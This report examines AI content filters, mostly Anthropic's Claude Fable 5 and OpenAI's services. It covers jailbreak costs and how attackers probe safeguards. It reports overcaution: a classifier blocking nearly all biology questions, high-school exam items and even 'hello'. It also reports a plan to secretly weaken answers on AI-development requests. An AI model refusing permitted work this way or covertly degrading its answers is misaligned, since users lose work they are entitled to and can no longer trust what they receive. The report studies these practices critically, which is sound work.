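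Part of the problem is where the services set their thresholds. On a third set, of 7,800 mostly machine-written texts with implicit hate, Perspective caught only 24.6% of the hateful ones but wrongly flagged just 1.2% of the harmless ones. Yet a hateful text chosen at random received a higher score than a random harmless one 82.9% of the time. Perspective's scores were therefore much better at telling the texts apart than its decisions suggest, and a lower threshold would have caught more hate. (OpenAI's published miss rate on this set, 33.2%, does not fit the accuracy given beside it, which implies about 54%.)

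Hartmann and colleagues ran their tests between March and August 2024, before OpenAI released its current moderation model. Most of the texts were social-media posts and comments rather than chatbot prompts, so the table is better evidence about which kinds of hate are hard to detect than about how the services rank today.

### Languages other than English

Guards learn mostly from English examples. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) reviews several multilingual test sets and concludes that protection often weakens outside English, though how much depends on the guard. *Unlocking LLM Safeguards for Low-Resource Languages via Reasoning and Alignment* (2025) extended English test sets to five other languages. On one test, the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 scored between 74.6 and 79.9 out of 100, depending on the language, and the 1-billion-parameter version scored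 between 62.4 and 72.7. The score was macro-F1, which averages performance on harmful and harmless items, so it does not show whether the guards missed more harm or raised more false alarms.

A test set translated from English keeps English insults and topics, so it misses much of what makes other languages difficult to screen. *UbuntuGuard* (2026) tested guards on African languages with material grounded in local cultures. Every model family scored highest in English, where the 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss-safeguard reached an F1 of 97.3. *UbuntuGuard* describes such English scores as a deceptive ceiling because they do not carry over to languages with little training data.

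Filters also struggle with local varieties of English. *Lost in Localization* (2025) tested commercial services on Singlish, the everyday English of Singapore, which borrows from Malay and Chinese languages. OpenAI's moderation service had an F1 of 64.8 in its best category of harm and 5.6 in its worst. Amazon's Bedrock filter ranged from 27.2 to 71.2. These scores reflect the difficulty of each category as well as the difficulty of the language, but an F1 of 5.6 means the filter was almost useless for that category in Singlish. These results are consistent with OpenAI's reported gains across forty languages, since a model can improve in every language and still be weak in many of them.

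### Conversations in which no single message is alarming

A filter that checks only the latest message can miss signs of suicide risk that are spread across several messages. Suppose someone tells a chatbot that they have found a new home for their dog, later asks how to leave their savings to a sister, and the next evening asks about the lethal dose of paracetamol. Each message has an innocent explanation, but all three together would worry a friend. The filter would check only the last question, which a nurse might also ask.

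*Conf-Guard* (2026) notes that most classifiers judge single messages and cannot use the earlier conversation. According to *TRACE* (2026), Llama Guard 3 as Meta released it also scores individual messages. *TRACE* adapted it by giving it the whole conversation and telling it to consider where the requests were heading. This supplies the missing context but gives the guard more text to process at each check.

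Hu and Young both tested only single messages, so their recall figures don't measure how well filters handle cases like this. The evidence on long conversations comes mostly from tests of the models themselves. *SafeMT* (2025) tested models that accept images in conversations of two to eight turns, and harmful answers generally became more common as the conversations grew longer. In *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (2026), the model that ranked sixth for safety on single messages ranked first in conversations, and the one that ranked third fell to eighth. If models' own refusals weaken in long conversations, filters have more harmful content to catch there, but researchers have tested filters least in that setting.

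### What a second filter adds

Filters that read the same whole conversation can still disagree, because they look for different categories of harm. *AI Content Moderation in Therapy Conversations* (2026) compared three filters on 258 therapy dialogues, each judged as a complete transcript. OpenAI's moderation model flagged 2% as unsafe, Google's ShieldGemma 1%, and Llama Guard 3 28%. About 90% of Llama Guard's flags were for "specialized advice", a category that covers medical, legal and financial guidance. Therapists routinely give advice, so most of the difference came from the list of categories rather than the ability to recognise danger. A short list can also make a filter miss harmful content. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, and it missed most of the harmful items in Hu's test set, which included fourteen types.

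Even filters with the same task and nearly the same average score can make very different mistakes. Hu tested three general-purpose models with similar F1 scores:

| Model | F1 | Harmful items missed | Harmless items flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.863 | 8.7% | 18.6% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.853 | 19.4% | 9.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.843 | 24.9% | 5.7% |

Out of 1,000 harmful items, Qwen2.5-32B would miss 87 and GPT-4.1 mini would miss 249, although the two models have similar F1 scores.

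A service can run two filters and, unlike in a cascade, block whatever either one flags. How much this helps depends on whether the filters miss the same items. If they miss shares *m*₁ and *m*₂ of harmful content, and *r* is the correlation between their misses, then

share missed by both = *m*₁*m*₂ + *r* × √(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁)*m*₂(1 − *m*₂))

Two filters that each miss 20% of harmful content together miss 4% if their misses are unrelated (*r* = 0) and 12% if *r* is 0.5. If they always miss the same items (*r* = 1), they still miss 20%. If each filter also wrongly flags 5% of harmless messages and these mistakes are unrelated, together they wrongly flag nearly 10%.

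Providers should not assume that *r* is close to 0. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026), on checks for AI agents' actions, cites earlier research in which language models from different vendors agreed on most of the cases where both were wrong. A second filter from another company may therefore make the same mistakes as the first. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) notes that researchers who combine safeguards for language models have generally not measured how far the errors differ, although statistical methods for doing so have long existed. Hu has published every model's decision on every item, so a developer can count the harmful items that any two of those models both miss.

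Services can instead send uncertain cases to a human reviewer, but this works only if the filter tends to be unsure when it is wrong. When Hu set aside the half of the items on which Qwen2.5-32B was least confident, the model's error rate fell from 13.6% to 4.4%. OLMo-2-7B still got 24.7% of the remaining items wrong, because it was often confident when it let harmful content through.

### What deliberate attackers achieve

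Recall on a fixed test set is a poor measure of how well filters stop someone who keeps trying until something works. The usual measure is the time or money such a person needs to succeed, which reflects all of a service's safeguards together, including the model's own refusals.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the older system and more than 7 hours in the newer one. The institute expects a novice would need far longer. It has still found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested. The jailbroken systems gave prohibited answers about as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

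The improvement is also uneven. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, describes a single model that took the speaker's team about 5 hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. Companies have concentrated their strongest filters on a few subjects, and that protection does not automatically extend to others. Across the models in a public competition, the institute also found almost no relationship between general ability and resistance to attack. It attributes the differences in resistance mainly to how much effort companies put into their defences.

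FAR.AI's more recent *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates how much an attacker using FAR.AI's automated tools would spend to find a jailbreak that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field. The estimated cost of covering every field tested was $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and less than $300 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no such jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

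The UK institute broke GPT-5.6's safeguards using specialists who had inside information, whereas FAR.AI's estimate is for an attacker who puts in little effort. FAR.AI warns that with expertise it found about ten times as many jailbreaks for some models. The comparison between the four models is more informative than the dollar amounts, because all four faced the same attacks under the same conditions.

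### A theoretical limit on filtering

Developers fix many of these weaknesses once they know about them. But Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that for some models, no amount of work could produce a filter that makes them safe.

The main theorem covers filters that read prompts and run much faster than the model they protect. For almost any varied source of innocent prompts, there is a model and a source of harmful prompts for which no such filter can tell the harmful prompts from the innocent ones. The proof relies on the model being able to do computation that the faster filter doesn't have time to do.

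The theorem assumes that the filter's developers can try prompts on the model, but that the filter lacks full access to the model's internal workings. It also requires the filter to let innocent prompts through, since otherwise the filter could block everything. Finally, the proof assumes the existence of time-lock puzzles, messages that take little computing to write but a set amount to read. Ball and colleagues consider the gap in computing power between filter and model realistic, because a filter as powerful as the model would be about as expensive to run, and someone would have to make sure that the filter was safe too.

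They also proved that for every model, there is another whose harmful answers no efficient output filter can distinguish from the original model's answers, even if the filter runs for longer than the model. This applies where harm is difficult to judge from the answer itself. Their example is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients. They point out that an output filter is easy to build where harm is easy to recognise, so the result does not mean that a filter must miss plainly written instructions for a weapon.

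The theorems show that such models can exist, but not that Claude, GPT or any other model in use is one of them. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the models they construct may behave in contrived ways. The theorems also do not estimate how much a real filter misses. Ball and colleagues proved that no filter of the kinds they studied can be guaranteed to work for every possible model, which is narrower than their conclusion that filters outside a model cannot make it safe. The main theorem does not cover activation probes, because they read the model's internal state.

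## How often is harmless content blocked, and who pays for it?

Harmful requests are so rare that most of what a filter stops can be harmless, even if the filter seldom makes a mistake.

Suppose a service handles 1,000,000 exchanges, 100 of them harmful, and its filter flags 95% of harmful exchanges with a false positive rate of 0.05%. The filter flags 95 harmful exchanges and about 500 harmless ones, so its precision, the share of flagged exchanges that are harmful, is 16%. At a false positive rate of 0.38%, it would flag about 3,800 harmless exchanges, and precision would fall to about 2.4%.

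In this illustration, the number of harmful exchanges and the recall are hypothetical. The two figures used as false positive rates come from Anthropic's results for its weapons classifiers, but the first is a flag rate and the second is an increase in refusals.

| Harmful exchanges per million | Recall | False positive rate | Harmful flagged | Harmless flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
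| 100 | 95% | 0.38% | 95 | 3,800 | 2.4% |
| 100 | 95% | 0.05% | 95 | 500 | 16% |
| 100 | 100% | 0.05% | 100 | 500 | 17% |
| 100 | 95% | 0.01% | 95 | 100 | 49% |
| 1,000 | 95% | 0.05% | 950 | 500 | 66% |

Perfect recall barely improves precision, because the filter would catch only five more harmful exchanges. Cutting the false positive rate helps far more. As a rough rule, most of a filter's flags are correct only if its false positive rate is lower than the share of traffic that is harmful. That share is one in 10,000 in the first four rows.

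A filter with low precision can still be worth using. At 0.05%, the filter stops about five harmless exchanges for each harmful one it catches, and at 0.38% it stops about forty. It may be worth interrupting five chemistry lessons to stop one request for help with a nerve agent, but not to stop one rude joke.

False alarms also tend to be concentrated among particular people. If biology questions made up 1% of this traffic and accounted for all 500 false alarms, the filter would wrongly stop 5% of them, a hundred times the average rate.

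### Claude Fable 5 at launch

Claude Fable 5 is the best-documented case of a provider knowingly accepting many false positives. Anthropic released it in June 2026 with Claude Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted for a small group of vetted organisations. Fable 5's classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing one). When a classifier flagged a request in Anthropic's own apps, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead.

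At launch, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. A session can contain many requests, so this figure is not comparable with the 0.05% flag rate of the narrower weapons system. If every session had 20 requests and flags occurred at random, 5% of sessions would correspond to about 0.26% of requests. Flags probably cluster in the same sessions, which would make the share of requests higher. The 5% is also an average across biologists and people who never mention biology, and it includes correct flags as well as mistakes.

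Earlier Claude models had blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. Anthropic gave two reasons for blocking more. It was concerned about well-resourced groups seeking help with dangerous research, and its models had become better at real laboratory problems. In one test, Mythos-class models did better than specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the outer shell of a virus used to deliver gene therapy. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

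Fable 5 therefore launched "with almost all biology queries blocked", according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). The company divides biology requests into four groups: clearly harmful, dual-use, very likely harmless, and clearly harmless. Anthropic meant the classifier to stop the first two, and had it stop the third as a safety margin, which was very wide at launch. The nurse's question about a lethal dose of paracetamol and many questions from a school biology class would almost certainly have gone to Opus 4.8.

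### The August retuning

Anthropic narrowed the margin in August. Its researchers rewrote the rules in the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, and asked experts inside and outside the company for comments. They generated new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's testing, the update reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. Users should notice the difference mostly when they ask about symptoms, lab results or coursework, and the company also expects Fable 5 to give clinicians more help.

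Of every 1,000 biology requests that the first classifier diverted, the new one diverts about 150, an 85% cut. If it still stops nearly everything harmful or dual-use, as Anthropic intends, then at least 85% of the original diversions were requests that the company was willing to allow two months later.

Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, which announced the next version in September, describes the 85% more narrowly, as the fall in how often the safeguards fire on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. That description leaves out harmful and dual-use requests and does not cover the total number of fallbacks.

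Neither announcement reports the classifier's recall, the share of harmful content it catches, before and after the change. Anthropic checked only that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research. A provider can always reduce fallbacks by raising the threshold, but the classifier then misses more harmful content. Anthropic attributes the improvement to a classifier that better distinguishes harmless requests from dual-use ones. The retraining makes that plausible, but confirming it would require measuring recall on the same test before and after.

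Anthropic also loosened its cybersecurity filter in September, and expects users of Claude Code, its programming tool, to see about 60% fewer interventions per session than under Fable 5's earlier safeguards. Part of that reduction comes from allowing Fable 5.1 to look for software vulnerabilities, which Fable 5 was not allowed to do, so some of the requests that now get through were correctly blocked under the old rules. The filter still diverts penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses) and requests to write exploits.

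### What outside tests found

The launch filter immediately blocked questions that companies use to compare AI models. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, reports that the testing firm Vals AI scored Fable 5 in two ways, once with Opus 4.8 answering the blocked questions and once with every blocked question counted as a failure. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18% with Opus 4.8's answers, which put it in second place, and 55.56% without them, which put it in 94th.

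The gap of almost 38 percentage points comes from questions that the filter blocked and Opus 4.8 then answered correctly. These are exam questions, so nearly all of the blocks were false positives. But on Vals AI's overall index of economically useful work, counting blocks as failures lowered the score only from 75.14% to 74.92%. A developer who looked only at the index would hardly notice a filter that could make the product unusable for building a chemistry tutor.

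The same two scores show how much the fallback matters. Someone using Anthropic's apps would have received a good answer to most of these questions, though from a different model. Automatic switching is off by default in the API, so a developer using it gets no answer to a blocked request unless they have set up a fallback.

Other evaluators recorded different rates because they asked about different subjects. Artificial Analysis, another testing firm, saw fallbacks on roughly 8% of the tasks in its main index, mostly science questions. Evaluators reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of tasks on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long tasks that models carry out with tools.

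*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* tried to measure false positives directly in a smaller test. It names no author, which makes its reliability harder to judge, but it explains its method in detail. The tester took the first 15 questions in each of eight subjects from MMLU, a public collection of multiple-choice exam questions, and ran each question in a separate session. A script recorded whether Fable 5 answered or returned an error. Opus 4.8 received the same questions as a control and answered all 120.

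| Subject | Questions blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

The blocked questions included one about natural selection in giraffes and one about how long muscles take to recover their energy stores after intense exercise. Because Opus 4.8 answered every question, a fault in the test software probably didn't cause the blocks.

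The overall block rate of 36% (43 of 120) depends on the choice of subjects. A test with more philosophy would have produced a lower rate and one with more biology a higher one, so the figure doesn't show how often the filter blocks ordinary requests. The samples are also too small to support some of the conclusions drawn from them. The anonymous author emphasises that the filter blocked high-school biology more often than virology, but with 15 questions on each, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about one time in ten. The broad pattern is more reliable because it agrees with Anthropic's account of the launch and with Vals AI, which reported that Fable 5 refused nearly all biology questions. The results should not be applied to the current version of the filter, which Anthropic retrained in August, after the test.

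### Was the broad filter justified?

Anthropic argues that the realistic alternative was to hold Fable 5 back until the classifier was more precise, which would have delayed it by weeks or months for everyone, including the many users who never ask about biology. The company also argues that a false positive frustrates someone, while misuse of a model this capable in biology could be catastrophic.

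That reasoning fits the threshold rule for calibrated scores. If a miss is a million times as bad as a false alarm, the service should flag anything with more than about a one-in-a-million chance of being harmful. Sending the flagged request to Opus 4.8 makes a false alarm even less harmful, since the user usually gets an answer.

Anthropic adds that people with dangerous aims can disguise their work as ordinary research. Some legitimate research also looks alarming. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, scientists isolated the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A filter that judged research by its wording would block some legitimate work and let some weapons research through.

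This is a good argument for a wide margin around professional research but a much weaker one for blocking school biology. The answer to a question about giraffes is no use to a weapon-maker, and a harmful question would be hard to disguise as one. The probe also found that Opus 4.8 would answer such questions, so diverting them withheld nothing from an attacker. The only remaining reason to block them is the time it would have taken to build a classifier that could tell them from harmful ones. Anthropic built one about two months after launch, which is consistent with its estimate of the delay.

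Fortune (2026) reported sharp criticism in June from open-source researchers and from AI safety experts who usually side with Anthropic, partly over hidden restrictions on AI research. Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and made those restrictions visible, but warned that users might get more false positives while it refined the classifiers. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* objects that customers can't know how much of the model's ability they are buying, because scores measured without the filter describe a model the public can't use, and those measured with it can become outdated whenever Anthropic retunes it.

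Much of the disagreement depends on how much the filter reduced real misuse, and the published evidence on that is incomplete. At launch, Anthropic reported that testers in its reward programme had found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours, although the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short test. These results suggest that the safeguards were hard to get past, but not how much less protection a narrower biology filter would have given.

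### Researchers, clinicians and writers

People who work in a filtered field get most of the false positives. *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* reports the experience of Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Gates Foundation's Institute for Disease Modeling. In Claude Code, the classifier switched Famulare to Opus 4.8 on the first message of essentially every session, including one message that contained only "hello!".

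Famulare's report does not establish why this happened. The classifier may have reacted to something other than the message. Anthropic's checks cover everything the model reads, including saved memory, connected services and files, so text the user did not type can trigger a block. Whatever the cause, errors that recur in every session are very different from the occasional errors that an average rate suggests.

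The August update helped clinicians and students more than laboratory scientists. Fable models still divert a large fraction of questions on virology, toxicology and drug design, and Anthropic advises against using them for professional biology research. In the same month, Anthropic announced cheaper subscriptions for academic laboratories and credits of up to $50,000 per research project. A physicist could spend the credits on Anthropic's most capable public model, but biology and chemistry researchers remained limited to Opus-class models.

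Under the new rules, a nurse's question about paracetamol falls under both ordinary clinical questions, which Anthropic wants Fable 5 to answer, and toxicology, which the classifier still treats as dual-use.

Fiction writers have complained about Google's filters. The AI Downside's *Gemini's Stricter Filters Are Refusing Harmless Prompts* (2026) collects posts from users who believe an August update to the Gemini app made it block stories that mention blood or injury. One user reported that the app treated a question about converting a document to Markdown, a simple text format, as a security risk. This evidence is weak because the website exists to document AI's failings, people who post complaints are not a representative sample, and the article gives conflicting dates for one of its main sources. The posts show the kind of mistake that users notice, but not how often it happens.

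### Filters that react to the names of groups

Classifier errors can also affect some groups of people more than others. Perspective and an early version of OpenAI's classifier learned from their training examples to treat the names of some groups as signs of abuse.

Hartmann and colleagues found that the problem persisted in commercial services in 2024. The services missed much implicit hate, but they also blocked too much counter-speech (replies that challenge hatred), too many slurs reclaimed by members of the targeted group, and too much harmless text about Black, LGBTQIA+, Jewish and Muslim people. Someone who asks a chatbot to help report racist abuse may have to name the group and quote the insult, and both can lead such a classifier to flag the request.

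Lowering the threshold to catch more implicit hate would probably make this worse. It would better protect people from abuse but also block more of their own harmless messages. To find out how often this happens, a service has to measure false positives separately for text about each group, because the overall rate can be low even when the rate for a small group is high.

The audit mostly used social-media posts and comments, and it predates the current systems, so it can't show how often chatbots make these mistakes today. Anthropic's announcements about Fable 5 break down the reduction in false positives by subject but not by the language or identity of the people affected.

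### Paying for a blocked request

Some customers also pay for requests that the filter stops. The billing rules depend on the subject of the request and when the block happens, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*.

| When the filter acts | What the customer pays |
|---|---|
| Before any output, on biology, distillation or frontier AI development | The blocked request |
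| Before any output, on any other subject | Nothing |
| Partway through an answer | The input and the text already sent |
| When another model then answers | That model's answer, charged separately at its own rates |

(For the last case, Anthropic gives a credit because the second model cannot reuse the first model's stored processing of the conversation.)

A single blocked request costs little. Fable 5.1 costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Suppose a biologist attaches 50,000 tokens of papers, and the filter stops the request before the model writes anything. At the full input price, the blocked request costs 50 cents, and the biologist then pays Opus 5's rates for the answer. If the filter had stopped the answer after 1,000 tokens, the blocked part would have cost 55 cents. These charges would add up for a company that sends thousands of such documents a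 day.

Anthropic charges for these blocks to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. Otherwise, an attacker could test a filter thousands of times for free. The company chose the three subjects because its false positive rates were lowest there as of September 2026.

Even when the false positive rate is low, most of the people charged may not be attackers. In the example at the start, the rate was 0.05%, but 84% of the flagged exchanges were harmless. Anthropic has not given the precision of these classifiers, so we can't tell whether billing mostly affects attackers. It also charges for biology blocks, where researchers are the most likely to trigger the filter by accident, but not for cybersecurity blocks that arrive before any output.

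A false positive can disrupt the user's work as well as waste tokens. After a switch to another model, the flagged message stays in the conversation, so returning to Fable may trigger the filter again until the user edits that message. In the MMLU test, blocks appeared as errors in Claude Code, and the tester warned that one such error could halt a larger job shared by several AI agents.

### Access for verified professionals

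Providers' main remedy is to check who the user is and then loosen the filter. The check gives them information that a classifier can't get from the text of a request. If vetting also reduced harmful exchanges from 100 per million to one per million, only about 0.2% of the exchanges blocked by a filter with the same error rates would be harmful.

Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three levels of access for security professionals, who apply for the one that suits their work. All three include Mythos 5.1 and have fewer blocking classifiers than the public models, whose safeguards "block most cyber work". Anthropic developed a separate Life Sciences Verification Program with the US government. It loosens the biology filter for professional research but keeps the other safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the later Mythos 5.2 model is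 available only to vetted organisations, which apply through the same two programmes.

Verified users give up some privacy in return for less blocking. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA : Anthropic étend son Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes security specialists accepting closer monitoring to use Claude without its filters, but Anthropic promises only to reduce blocking, not to end it. The monitoring guards against misuse by a dishonest member or someone with a stolen account, who would otherwise have a dangerous model with fewer checks. But a security firm whose contracts forbid sharing clients' data may be unable to join the programme.

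OpenAI also loosens its filters for vetted users, and acknowledges in its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that the standard safeguards can cause "high friction for some researchers". The programme is for selected institutions that have service agreements with OpenAI, and the company considers their biosafety and security controls before granting access.

These conditions favour large, established organisations. An independent researcher or a small laboratory may work just as carefully but lack a service agreement or a formal security programme. Location also affects access. When Fable 5.1 came out in September, Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations, and Anthropic was still working with the US government to extend access to partners abroad. At that time, a qualified virologist in Nairobi could face the same filter as an anonymous member of the public.

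Verification does not help students and patients, who have no professional status to verify. Nurses do have one, but a programme for research and development is not meant for questions that come up on a hospital ward. Verification also does not help a novelist whose story mentions blood or a person whose message names their own religion. No credential would show that their requests are harmless, so they need a more accurate classifier.

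## What are users told, and what do they come to expect?

When a filter stops a harmless request, the user can rephrase it, try another service or apply for looser settings, but only if they know that a filter acted. Some services tell users why a request was blocked and which model answered instead. Others return only an error code. In June 2026, Anthropic launched a model that would weaken some answers without telling users.

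### What a user or developer sees

Suppose the nurse asks Fable about paracetamol in one of Anthropic's apps, and the classifier treats the question as toxicology. The app shows a notice that the model has switched and labels the answer with the name of the model that wrote it. According to Anthropic, that model is currently Opus 5 for biology, chemistry and AI development, and Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity. The conversation then stays on Opus until the user switches back. Users can also turn automatic switching off, in which case a block pauses the conversation and they can edit the message or send it to a less capable model.

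When a request is blocked, developers get a reason that their software can read. It consists of a category, such as "cyber" or "bio", and a short explanation, such as Anthropic's example that the request "could enable cyber harm". Both fields are empty when the block fits none of the named categories. The reason doesn't identify the passage that caused the block, so a developer who sent a long document has to guess which part to change. A more precise reason would help that developer, but also anyone probing the filter.

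OpenAI's API returns the error code "cyber_policy" both when it stops a single request on cybersecurity grounds and when OpenAI has suspended a customer's access to the model. A developer therefore can't tell from the code alone whether to change the request or contact support.

| Situation | What arrives |
|---|---|
| Claude app, automatic switching on | A notice, and an answer labelled with the other model's name |
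| Claude app, automatic switching off | A paused conversation |
| Claude API, no fallback | An empty or unfinished answer marked as a refusal, usually with a category and an explanation |
| Claude API, with fallback | Another model's answer, usually with a marker at the point where the models changed |
| OpenAI API, one request stopped | A "cyber_policy" error, sometimes partway through an answer |
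| OpenAI API, access suspended | A "cyber_policy" error |

Developers can easily miss some of these signals. Anthropic's API reports a blocked request as a successful one, so software that checks only for errors may show the user a blank reply. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* explains that when an answer is streamed, the reason it stopped comes at the end. By then the user may have read text that Anthropic tells developers to discard.

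The model name an app shows can also be wrong. If a filter stops a streamed answer partway and the developer has set up a fallback, a second model continues from the text so far. The stream names the first model, Fable, at the start, so an app that reads the name only there will attribute the whole answer to Fable. For about an hour afterwards, the API can send later messages in that conversation straight to the second model. Those answers correctly name the second model, but they don't include a marker showing that a switch happened.

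### Fable 5's hidden restriction

When Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, its apps already notified users when they blocked content related to biology or cybersecurity. But in the 319-page system card, a document on the model's abilities and safety, Anthropic wrote that safeguards would limit Claude's effectiveness on requests about frontier AI development and would "not be visible to the user". These requests included questions about designing AI chips or building the systems that train large models. Anthropic has since rewritten that passage, but the programmer Simon Willison quoted it at length in a blog post (Willison, 2026).

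Fable 5 would answer these requests itself rather than pass them to another model, but Anthropic would weaken the answers. According to the system card, Anthropic could do this by changing the model's prompt, adding numbers to its activations to steer its behaviour, or applying a small amount of extra training. The user would get an answer from Fable 5 that looked like any other.

Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations sent 0.1% of all traffic, Fable 5 would have weakened about 30% of the answers they received. AI developers probably send more requests than the average customer, which would make that percentage lower.

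Objections came within hours, and Goldman (2026) collected many of them in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Nathan Lambert, who researches open models, called it "appalling" to lose access to the best models "in an under the table fashion". Dean Ball, a former White House technology adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage" and thought it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolies.

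Other critics objected to the restriction itself. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast.ai pointed out that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier AI research while hindering everyone else, which would increase its lead. Behnam Neyshabur, who had worked at Anthropic, suggested that AI research on cancer and Alzheimer's disease would suffer.

Anthropic reversed the policy on 10 June, the day after the release, and apologised. It promised that flagged requests would visibly go to Opus 4.8 and that developers would receive a reason. On 11 June it revised the system card and recorded the change in a list of corrections.

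That answered the complaint about secrecy, but Anthropic kept the restriction. Anthropic's revised *System Card* (2026) says the company worries about speeding up other developers who may lack comparable safeguards. It adds that the company's terms of service already forbid customers to build competing models with Claude. In Quiroz-Gutierrez's *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (2026), a spokesperson also cites national security, saying Claude could help foreign adversaries improve their chips.

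In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says the restriction is legitimate even if Anthropic's motives are partly commercial, but he considers the secrecy a serious mistake. A narrow set of AI development tasks still triggers a switch in the current Fable models.

### Can a hidden limit be better than a visible one?

In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic gave a practical reason for hiding the limit. People can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden safeguard can be narrower, which let the company launch quickly "with very few false positives".

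Each time attackers see a request blocked, they learn something about what the filter catches. The provider therefore has to block some harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones, as Anthropic did with biology. If attackers can't tell when they have triggered the filter, the provider can block fewer of these harmless requests. Anthropic's warning that false positives might increase fits this account.

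The argument is weaker for this restriction than for most. The restriction targeted AI developers, who evaluate models professionally and were more likely than other customers to notice a drop in quality. Anthropic had also announced the policy, so these developers knew to look for one.

Hiding the limit also makes its mistakes hard to find. Anthropic asks users to report wrong blocks and uses those reports to narrow its filters, but users can't report blocks they don't know about. Outsiders couldn't check whether false positives really were rare, and Anthropic would have had to rely on its own tests.

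The most serious problem is that users can no longer tell a weak answer from a restricted one. If a researcher asks Fable 5 to test a new training method and the code it writes performs badly, the method may be poor, the model may have made an ordinary mistake, or the safeguard may have weakened the code. A researcher who can't tell which might abandon a good idea. The 0.03% figure covers only the answers that Anthropic expected to weaken, but anyone working on related problems would have reason to doubt the other answers they receive too.

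A visible refusal delays that researcher and may cost them money, but it doesn't mislead them. That seems a good reason to accept a broader filter when the restriction covers a whole field of legitimate work. The case for secrecy would be stronger if the filter covered something that almost no honest user asks for, because very few people would then receive a misleading answer.

### OpenAI's switching of sensitive chats

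ChatGPT users had a similar dispute with OpenAI in 2025. That September, the company began testing a system that could send individual messages to a different model when the conversation turned to sensitive or emotional topics. Willison (2025) reproduces a statement from Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, who promised that the chatbot would tell users which model was active "when asked". The Decoder pointed out that users who did not ask might never notice the switch.

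Many of the people who objected were paying subscribers who had chosen an older model, GPT-4o. One, quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*, complained of "silent overrides" and called the menu for choosing a model "basically UI theater".

Labelling a model switch did not satisfy every user. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *GPT‑5 Used Despite Selecting GPT‑4o*, a user reports an "undisclosed model substitution" because answers kept arriving with the label "GPT-5 used", although that label disclosed the switch. The user objected more to the change in tone and emotional depth in creative conversations, and to OpenAI overriding a choice it appeared to offer.

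OpenAI switched users to models that it thought would handle distress better, whereas Anthropic's hidden restriction on Fable 5 was meant to make some answers less useful. A discreet notice may be better for someone in distress, who might take a prominent one as a rejection. But an adult writing a sad story gets switched too, and without a notice they can't tell why the style has changed.

OpenAI also switched models in its coding tool, Codex, before Fable 5 came out. When monitors detected suspicious cybersecurity activity, OpenAI sent requests meant for GPT-5.3-Codex to the less capable GPT-5.2. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, only a test version of the command-line program showed a notice of the switch at first, with other versions due to follow within days. Developers could find the model's name in their request logs, but most users would have had no reason to look there.

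### How people react to refusals and partial answers

Users often complain publicly about filters. *Understanding the Challenges and Opportunities of Generative AI Apps* (2025) analysed app reviews and found that 55% of those discussing content policy were dissatisfied and 28% were positive. The most common complaint, at 29%, was that the app blocked harmless prompts. Another 23% concerned limits on mature or violent stories. People who write reviews are not typical users, so experiments give better evidence of how refusals affect users.

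Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, had 480 people in the United States rate eight chatbot replies each, 3,840 in all. The questions were neutral, but participants had to imagine a given motive for asking each one. For example, they might imagine wanting classic jokes for a light-hearted book, or wanting them to use against a group of people. The chatbot then gave one of five kinds of reply. The table applies each kind to the nurse's question.

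| Reply | What the nurse would get |
|---|---|
| Direct refusal | "I can't answer that." |
| Refusal with an explanation | A refusal and the reason for it |
| Redirection | A refusal and an offer of related information, such as how hospitals treat overdoses |
| Partial answer | General facts about paracetamol, with no dose and no sign that anything is missing |
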